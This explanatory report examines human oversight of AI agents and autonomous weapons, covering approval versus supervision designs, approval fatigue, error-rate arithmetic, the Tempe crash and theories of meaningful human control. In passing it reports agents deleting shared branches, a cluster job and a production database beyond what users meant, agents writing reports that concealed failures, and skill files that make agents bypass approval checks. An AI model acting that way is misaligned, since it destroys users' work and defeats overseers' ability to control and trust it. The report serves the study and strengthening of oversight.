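# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems, and how automated controls can create a false sense of security

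## What is human oversight, and why is it hard for systems that act on their own?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor a system, judge its outputs and can intervene. Laws, military policies and company rules call for it where a system's mistakes could do serious damage. Engineers in aviation and industrial control have worked for decades on how people should supervise automated systems. The problem has changed now that AI systems carry out tasks as well as give advice.

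*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a code project, and some sit only on the programmer's own machine while others sit on a server the whole team shares. The tool lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. The request was vague, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible. The programmer could still stop it by reading the command on the screen and refusing permission, or a filter (here a second AI model that checks proposed commands) could block it.

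In this case, Claude Code is an *autonomous system*, meaning that it selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Nobody told it that the job called for a bulk deletion on the server. More specifically, it is an *AI agent*, an autonomous system built on a language model that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent, but acknowledges that no agreed definition exists.

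The legal meaning of "autonomy" is even looser. The EU's AI Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that some degree of independence from human involvement is enough. A program that turns typed-in data into a recommendation qualifies. The legal category therefore includes much software that only advises. Much of the research on oversight concerns such software, so its findings may apply only partly to agents.

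The programmer who reads the command is the *overseer*, the person whose job is to monitor the system and intervene. Anthropic is the *provider*, the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the programmer's employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act makes the same distinction, and excludes from "deployer" anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The filter is an *automated control*, a technical measure that checks or limits a system without human involvement. Tests for bias are also automated controls.

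The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as active involvement with three parts: monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions, and being able to intervene. The programmer has to see the delete command, realise that it reaches the team's server, and have a way to refuse it. If any of these is missing, the branches are deleted. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be deliberate and carried out by named people trained for the role. They measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature on a form is not effective oversight in itself.

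### Before, during and after

People can oversee an autonomous system at three points. Before deployment, they test the system and decide what it can access; an administrator might block it from deleting anything on the shared server. During operation, someone sees the command and approves or stops it. Afterward, people read the logs, restore what they can and change the settings. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, practitioners already set constraints in advance, follow the agent as it runs and review the result. How much they do depends on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure.

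From here on, this report focuses mainly on oversight during operation. The European Data Protection Supervisor regards this as the highest-stakes stage because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Testing beforehand cannot replace it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work across many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Testing long sequences also takes far more resources than testing single answers.

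Review after the fact comes too late for anything that cannot be undone, but unlike watching in real time, it can reveal faults that show up only across many decisions. For example, an analyst with a month of loan decisions can tell whether the system treats two groups of applicants differently, which a reviewer cannot tell from a single decision. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which developers watch a system's behaviour across many tasks and retrain or redesign it.

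### Why acting makes oversight harder

People struggled to oversee automated systems long before AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at process plants and flight decks, where designers had automated what they could and left a human operator to watch the rest. Citing earlier experiments, she noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore needed automatic alarms, which raised the question of who would notice if the alarms failed. Automation later spread from machinery to decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or a loan, and caseworkers took on the operator's monitoring role. People overseeing AI agents have to watch a stream of actions, many of which take effect immediately.

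The first difficulty is the number of decisions people must make. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that coding agents that ask permission present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. People develop *approval fatigue*, meaning they pay less attention because they must approve many mostly harmless actions. Some stop looking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the system to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

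More requests for approval can therefore make oversight less effective at keeping a system safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this by comparing two guards for the same coding agent, one that passes five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that passes five hundred. The second guard nominally provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because it uses up the reviewer's attention. This result comes from a model of fatigue run on scored data, with no human subjects, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, also hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests increase, but leaves this for later work to test.

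Speed is a separate problem. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a software company, along with the backups. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds, according to the Australian Computer Society's news report *Gone in 9 seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD incident summary *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a more doubtful case, from a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted. If the figures are right, more than 450 files were deleted per second.

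A stop button is little help on that timescale unless someone is already poised to press it. A prompt before the deletion might have worked, because the command would not have run without permission, however fast the machine was. Speed is mainly a problem for human-on-the-loop designs, in which a person watches and can step in. A large number of approval requests gradually weakens human-in-the-loop designs, in which an action goes ahead only after a person approves it.

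Both kinds of failure do more harm when an action's effects are irreversible. If an agent edits a file under version control, a careless approval takes a few minutes to fix because the old version is still there, but if it emails a customer, nobody can unsend the message. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks, the traditional remedies, may be useless against such actions.

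Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool uses by agents running on its models and judged that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. It also judged that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but this share fell from 87% in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications, and it could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

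An agent's errors can also look like ordinary work. Anthropic describes its agents' typical misconduct as overeager, meaning that the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would allow. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete it. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what belongs to whom, such as assuming that a shared branch is its own. Neither case looks like an attack, and a competent colleague who made one wrong assumption might take the same steps.

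The approval prompt often hides that assumption. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 31 of its reports to prompts that displayed a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, in which the relevant cue has to be available and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In the example of the branches, the decisive fact is that colleagues may still be using some of them, and a programmer could read the delete command carefully without learning this.

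The agent's own explanation may not help either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to work at Google DeepMind that anticipates outsiders exploiting human reviewers by tiring them out or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

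### Counting misses and false alarms

The same arithmetic measures how well a person or a filter checks an agent's actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer stops 6 of the harmful actions and 20 harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 20 | 970 | 990 |

The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that get through, here 4 in 10, or 40%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops, here 20 in 990, or about 2%. Engineers often call the last two the "false-negative rate" and the "false-positive rate." Stricter review tends to lower the miss rate but raise the false alarm rate, and a reviewer who refuses everything makes the agent useless. More lenient review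 has the opposite effect, until the reviewer approves everything and offers no protection.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This reviewer makes the right call on 97.6% of the 1,000 actions, but someone who approved them all without reading them would be right on 99%.

The approval rate is also misleading. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the reviewer in the example approves almost the same proportion, 974 actions in 1,000, and still catches most of the harmful ones. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, someone has to know which actions were harmful and count how many were approved.

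The base rate also affects how often an alarm is justified. In the example, the reviewer stops 26 actions, of which 6, nearly a quarter, are harmful. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, at 10 in 10,000, and both error rates stayed the same, the reviewer would still stop 6 harmful actions but would also stop about 202 harmless ones, so only one stop in 35 would be justified. Although the reviewer would be no worse than before, people receiving its warnings would be tempted to ignore them or turn them off.

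These figures give every harm the same weight, though one of the four misses might be the deletion of a stray temporary file and another the deletion of the customer database. They also depend on someone judging which actions were harmful, and that judgment varies with context and with how much risk people will tolerate. For example, the command to delete the shared branches was correct to block if the programmer meant only the local ones, but blocking it was a false alarm if the programmer meant all of them.

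### Two claims to test

Much of the case for human oversight rests on the claim that it protects people, and the AI Act builds on that claim. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, oversight of high-risk systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The overseer therefore deals mainly with the risks that earlier measures leave. If those measures succeed, the remaining harmful cases will be rarer, and probably harder to recognise, than the ones already removed.

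The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that deployers, and the people affected by a system's decisions, may wrongly assume that a human operator will catch every anomaly. Gaube and colleagues describe an "illusion of human control", in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Meaningful human control means that people can actually influence what the system does and can fairly be held responsible for it, which requires considerably more than assigning someone to monitor it.

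The other claim is that automated controls can make human oversight seem unnecessary when it is still needed. A programmer who knows that a filter checks every risky command has less reason to read them. If the filter is weaker than the programmer thinks, it creates a *false sense of security*, a belief that a system is better controlled than it is because a safeguard is present. The claim fails when the filter catches more than the person would have, because relying on it is then good judgement. Anthropic took that view of its own product in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace step-by-step approval as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. It cited tests in which the check caught more dangerous commands than people did. The company still advises customers to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes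 to production infrastructure.

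## How does approving each action differ from supervising and stepping in?

Suppose the programmer is at lunch when the agent tries to delete the shared branches. If the tool needs permission for each command, the deletion waits until someone comes back to approve or reject it. If the programmer has set the tool to run freely and only watches it, the agent deletes the branches before the programmer returns.

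The two designs differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. In a *human-in-the-loop* design, the action waits for approval, while in a *human-on-the-loop* design, it proceeds unless the person watching stops it. This difference lets people classify a system without relying on its on-screen wording. For example, if a box headed "Approve this command?" runs the command when a countdown reaches zero, the design is on-the-loop and the heading is misleading.

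If an approver leaves, the system waits and the project is delayed, but if a supervisor leaves, the system keeps running unwatched. Requiring approval doesn't protect against an approver who is present but clicks "yes" without reading, because the action still runs. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* often approved requests without much thought because of being "in a rush to deliver something".

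A looser arrangement is for a person to set goals and limits and review the totals later. A shop manager might let an agent issue refunds of up to £50 and read the week's figures on Friday. The manager neither approves each refund nor watches them go out, so a refund going through doesn't mean the manager chose to allow it. Much work with coding agents is already close to this. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures are approximate because an AI model attributed the decisions. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani says people in his field usually hand over a bounded task and stay nearby,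 able to interrupt but mostly not involved.

### Which loop?

Engineers were drawing these distinctions by the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people could control undersea vehicles from a distance, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation. At level one a person does the work, and at level ten the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. The line between approval and supervision falls between levels five and six. At level five the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six it chooses an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level seven it acts and reports afterwards. If the notice at level six comes too late for the person to step in, the level is hardly different from level seven. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study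 of instruction files for AI agents, summarises the same continuum in three steps: the system may propose an action and leave the rest to the person, go ahead unless the person objects, or go ahead and report.

The debate over autonomous weapons made the loop terms familiar. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three groups. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and fire only on a human command, human-on-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons do so without any human input. The terms predate the report, which quotes a US Air Force document predicting that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring how certain decisions were carried out.

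Human Rights Watch wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, including any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. A formal power to override a weapon was therefore not enough to exempt it from the ban. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the Pentagon's policy used the term "semi-autonomous weapon system" for roughly what the campaigners called a human-in-the-loop weapon.

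The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI applied the terms to AI in general in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It defined human-in-the-loop as the ability of a person to intervene in every decision cycle, which it considered often neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop meant that people can intervene while designing the system and can monitor its operation. The group added "human-in-command", the ability to oversee the system's activity as a whole and to decide when and how to use it, which is close to the shop manager's position. These definitions don't specify what happens when the person says nothing. A weapon whose operator can veto every shot arguably allows intervention in every decision cycle, so it would count as in the loop under the group's definition, although Human Rights Watch would classify it as on the loop.

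Other writers define these roles differently. In a paper on military command, *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) give the person on the loop control over planning only, and let only the person in the loop start or stop the automation. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, defines humans on the loop as trainers who label data and correct mistakes to improve a model.

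A "human in the loop" may therefore be involved in single actions, whole tasks, or training and redesign, so it helps to ask which is meant. A programmer who approves a twelve-step plan and then lets the agent run is in the loop for the plan but, at best, on the loop for each step. A team that corrects a model's mistakes every month influences the next month's model but cannot stop a deletion as it happens.

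### A request that does not wait

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, describes a hard case for the definition in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In her scenario, a Reaper drone identifies the people in a vehicle in a remote area as enemy forces and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It asks its operators for authority to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating and has neither approved nor refused. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die.

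The drone was a human-on-the-loop weapon, even though it requested approval, because it went ahead with the strike without an answer. The operator had about fourteen seconds to veto the strike. An operator who knew this would have a reason to refuse first and think afterwards, but one who expected the drone to hold fire until answered would reasonably use all the available time to think. The scenario doesn't specify which the operator believed, but a request for permission can easily lead an operator to assume that the weapon will wait for an answer.

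Trabucco instead thinks it is a mistake to focus on the operator, because other people shaped the outcome earlier, including the developers who set the limits of the system's behaviour and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas. This fits well with the definition by silence, since somebody decided what the drone would do if no answer came, and that decision mattered more than anything the operator did in the fifteen seconds. She also objects to compulsory approval because a weapon that has to wait for a person loses the speed that makes autonomy useful, though she accepts that supervision alone falls short of a "positive action" by the operator. The objection is not very strong in her own scenario, where holding fire would have meant losing one chance to hit one vehicle.

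The case for letting a weapon fire unless someone stops it is stronger against incoming rockets, where waiting can also kill. Israel's Iron Dome, as Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, still has a human in the loop. The computer recommends a response, and the operator must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. If the operator does nothing, the rocket is not intercepted. Accounts conflict about the C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, but the military analyst Peter W. Singer wrote that the operator really has only a veto, with half a second to use it. Which account is right depends on whether the gun fires when the operator does nothing. For South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, that may depend on a setting. The robot could not fire without a human command, but an engineering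 journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

### Attention and time

Approving each action uses up the approver's attention. If an agent asks for permission 600 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to review, the approver spends 5 hours a day on them. If 1% of the requests are harmful, all but 3 minutes of that time goes to harmless ones. An approver with only one hour can give each request 6 seconds, or read 120 properly and approve the other 480 without reading them. If the approver also takes two minutes on average to notice each request, the agent waits a total of 20 hours for the 600 requests, and no one will keep using such a system for long.

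An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turns a person who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. This correlation between self-reports cannot show that the burden caused the approvals, but it is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

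Supervision saves attention but depends on time. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the harm becomes irreversible:

time to notice + time to understand and decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Suppose a supervisor takes 2 seconds to notice a problem, 4 to understand it and decide what to do, and 1 to press the stop button. If the harm is irreversible after 5 seconds, the supervisor's 7-second response is too late, even if they are fully attentive and correct in every judgement. Practice might save a second or two, but it is usually easier to extend the time before the harm becomes irreversible. A 10-second delay before the action takes effect raises that limit from 5 seconds to 15, and a folder that keeps deleted files for a month raises it to a month.

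A supervisor's time to step in starts running at the first sign of trouble, whether or not they are looking, which is a serious difficulty for people who supervise several systems at once. Someone who checks ten agents in turn, for 20 seconds each, leaves every one of them unwatched for three minutes at a stretch. Even with a single agent, long runs make continuous watching unrealistic. A turn in Claude Code is the agent's stretch of work before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

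### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with a driving system still under development, was driving itself at about 44 mph. Its safety driver had been told to watch the road, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and take over in an emergency. Nobody could approve each movement of a car at that speed, so the safety driver had to be on the loop, supervising the system and stepping in when needed.

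The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
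| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "other", vehicle or bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Is looking down |
| 1 | Is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
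| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but its software could not predict where she was going. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

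Uber chose the one-second suppression because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. It accepted a higher risk of missing real hazards and relied on the safety driver to deal with them. Once the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

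The Volvo had its own forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other 3. Volvo assumed its sensors worked ideally and had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a crash dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

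The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in about the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records did not support this.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. The lower figure is based on the car coming out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and needing 2.1 seconds to stop under maximum braking, which left a little under 2 seconds to notice, decide and move a foot. The supervisor in the earlier example, who needs 7 seconds, would also have failed here. A good driver can succeed because recognizing a person in the road takes very little interpretation, unlike understanding most commands that a coding agent runs. An alert 1.2 seconds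 before impact could not have led to a stop in time, so the design worked only if the driver noticed the danger before the software did.

The board named the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and insufficient state oversight of testing. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). The driver had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The board observed that the better an automated system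 is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure. Experiments on attention have found the same pattern.

One crash cannot show how well safety drivers perform in general, and a driver who is watching television is not doing the job that the design assumes. Still, the board described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency, so Uber should have planned for it. The false sense of security here came from the human overseer. Because Uber treated the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency, it could more easily accept a car that would not brake hard for a person it was about to hit. Uber later reduced that dependence by putting a second person back in the car, installing a camera system that alerts the driver after several seconds of looking away, keeping Volvo's emergency braking on and dropping the suppression. Fortune reported that Uber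 told the board its new software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

### Do experienced users supervise better, or less?

Many people who use coding agents choose to supervise them rather than approve each action. In Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, about 20% of new Claude Code users' sessions ran on full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking, compared with over 40% of experienced users' sessions. Users reach that higher level after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

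Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. On this view, users who move from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop") are still exercising oversight. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, but doesn't require approving every action.

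The interpretation is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with less reassuring ones. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, some of the increase in auto-approval may only reflect people changing the setting once they knew the tool. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. Both rates are averages across all users with a given level of experience, so they would look the same if the extra interruptions came mainly from cautious users who still approved each action, while users on auto-approval hardly looked at the screen.

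Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead, because turns differ in length. Anthropic's later study of expertise found that a novice's prompt sets off about 5 actions on average and an expert's about 12. At 5 interruptions per 100 turns for novices and 9 for experts, that gives one interruption per 100 actions for novices and one per 133 for experts. Interruptions would then rise with experience when counted per turn but fall when counted per action. This is only an illustration, since the later study rated people's expertise at a particular task, while the earlier one counted their sessions.

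It is also unclear whether more interruptions are a good sign. Anthropic reported that among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It took this as evidence that people could safely grant more autonomy. That may be right, but if a rise in interventions indicates active monitoring and a fall indicates a better agent, the number of interventions is a poor measure of the quality of oversight.

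The February study shows that experienced users as a group still intervene, but not whether they catch more harmful actions by supervising than they would by approving each action. It counts an interruption to correct coding style the same as one that prevents damage to a database. Comparing the two designs would require measuring the share of harmful actions that users miss under each, with the same tasks and the same harmful actions.

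### Choosing a design, or mixing them

Approval suits actions that are infrequent, hard to undo and able to wait. Payments to new suppliers are a reasonable example, because a company may make five a day and an hour's delay does little damage. Supervision is better when actions are numerous and mistakes are slow to do harm or easy to reverse, as when an agent edits files under version control. Approval is still the safer choice when harm would follow quickly and waiting would do little damage, so speed alone doesn't justify supervision.

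Oversight is difficult when actions are fast and irreversible and delay is dangerous, as in emergency braking and rocket defence. A person can neither approve these actions in time nor reliably step in, so people have to decide beforehand where the system may operate, what it may act on, and what it does when nobody responds. If those decisions cannot make the risk acceptable, the remaining option is not to use the system.

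Most coding agents mix the two approaches. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* lists approval prompts, permission modes, lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and tests that code must pass before the agent can save it to the project. It also cites Shavit and colleagues' recommendation that people approve consequential or irreversible actions. If rules let 570 of the 600 daily actions run and send the other 30 to a person, the approver's work falls from 5 hours to 15 minutes. The sorting is then the weak point, because a harmful action among the 570 runs without the approver seeing it, however carefully they read the other 30.

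The sorting can also change without the approver's knowledge. Developers often give agents "skills", which are files of instructions for a particular kind of job. A skill may cause an agent to bypass a check, for example with an instruction to add a "force" option to a command. The approver can then believe that risky commands still require approval when a file written by someone else has removed that requirement.

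Developers appear to want something like a mixture of approval and supervision. When *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked what would lead them to give agents more autonomy, 59% of the responses mentioned at least one of bounds, observability and reversibility. One respondent wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". Bounds reduce the number of approvals, observability helps people notice problems sooner, and reversibility gives them more time before harm becomes permanent.

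*Hedwig* (2026) proposes that an agent use a developer's past responses to decide when to ask for approval and when to proceed, because developers often learn how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while. It also calls for limits that the surrounding software can enforce, so that they do not depend solely on how the model interprets an instruction. These limits matter because a high approval rate can come from careful review or from fatigue, and the agent would learn to ask less often in either case.

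## When is human control meaningful?

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, began circulating papers in 2013 that called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks by autonomous weapons. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase's success partly to its ambiguity. Governments could agree that people ought to control autonomous weapons even if they disagreed about what counts as one.

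Roff and Moyes (2016) base their account of "meaningful" control on two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, does not control the machine in any real sense. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe a similar case, someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", in their 2015 primer on the subject, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) quote in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

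Such a person is in the loop, because the weapon waits for the button, but their "yes" reflects no judgement.

Roff and Moyes list what makes human control meaningful. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting. Someone has to act while that information is still current and be able to intervene in time, and people must be accountable for the result. The person pushing the button may be able to intervene, but has no information that would give them a reason to.

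### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, looked for a theory of meaningful human control and found one in the debate on free will, where philosophers ask what kind of control over an action makes a person responsible for it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call this *guidance control*, and the process that leads to the action must meet two conditions for a person to have it.

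The process has to respond to reasons, meaning that a person using it would, in a good range of circumstances, recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Severe agoraphobia can prevent this, as when someone sees a person in the street who needs help and knows they should go out, but is unable to. The process also has to be the person's own, meaning that they take responsibility for it. Anyone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome.

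Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the machine as part of the process by which people act. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon makes decisions partly through the weapon, so both demands apply to the commander and the weapon together, and each becomes a condition of meaningful human control.

*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons, and with the facts that bear on them. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. For a weapon that checks whether children are near a target, it has two parts:

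- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

The weapon must then act on the commander's reasons, for example by holding fire when it detects children. A record of correct answers is not enough to meet this condition. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well until researchers found that it was detecting snow. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

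The coding agent that tried to delete the old branches has much the same fault, because it responded to their age rather than to whether anyone still needed them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require tracking to have a level of reliability that is reasonable for the purpose, not perfection.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choices at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

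The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that commanders will judge when it is safe to use. The commanders may accept that this judgement is theirs, but have little training and overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it. The condition is useful before an accident as well as after one, because a person who knows a system's weaknesses and expects to answer for them has both the means and the motive to prevent harm.

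### Control without an operator

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system as it operates. The reasons a system tracks may belong to its designers or to legislators, and the person responsible for it may have finished working on it months earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot drive safely around pedestrians and cyclists. If planners gave such cars separate lanes, the cars might be under meaningful human control without supervision, because the road layout would keep them out of situations they could not handle.

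Some writers on weapons find this kind of control too permissive. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for a fixed target known in advance. They object to it for weapons that search for targets, especially those that circle an area for a long time, because civilians may arrive after the commander has decided.

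Roff and Moyes reach a similar conclusion from the law of armed conflict, which requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They infer that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack, and that general orders from higher up cannot replace that judgement. They also warn that militaries could stretch the word "attack" to cover more targets over a wider area and a longer period, until commanders have hardly any information on which to base their judgement.

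The tracking condition answers part of this objection. A weapon that carries out its strike after civilians have arrived is not responding to the commander's reasons, so it fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robotic weapons of 2018 would fail in this way on an open battlefield. They also doubted that existing military procedures could satisfy the tracing condition, since a general would have to judge how accurate a weapon was, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, how well it resisted tampering and how quickly the staff could shut it down. In practice, then, the theory was permissive only about weapons better than those of its time.

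Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to stop malfunctions from killing civilians, to keep someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. A very reliable weapon and a well-informed commander might achieve the first two aims without a live operator, but they cannot achieve the third if the machine picks the target. Anyone who believes that human dignity requires a person to decide on each killing will therefore find tracking and tracing too weak, however good the machine becomes. This objection matters much less for a self-driving car, where the main concern is whether it hits anyone.

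The theory also holds that a person can have meaningful control over a weapon and still use it wrongly. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, is guilty because the weapon is under meaningful human control.

### What the overseer needs

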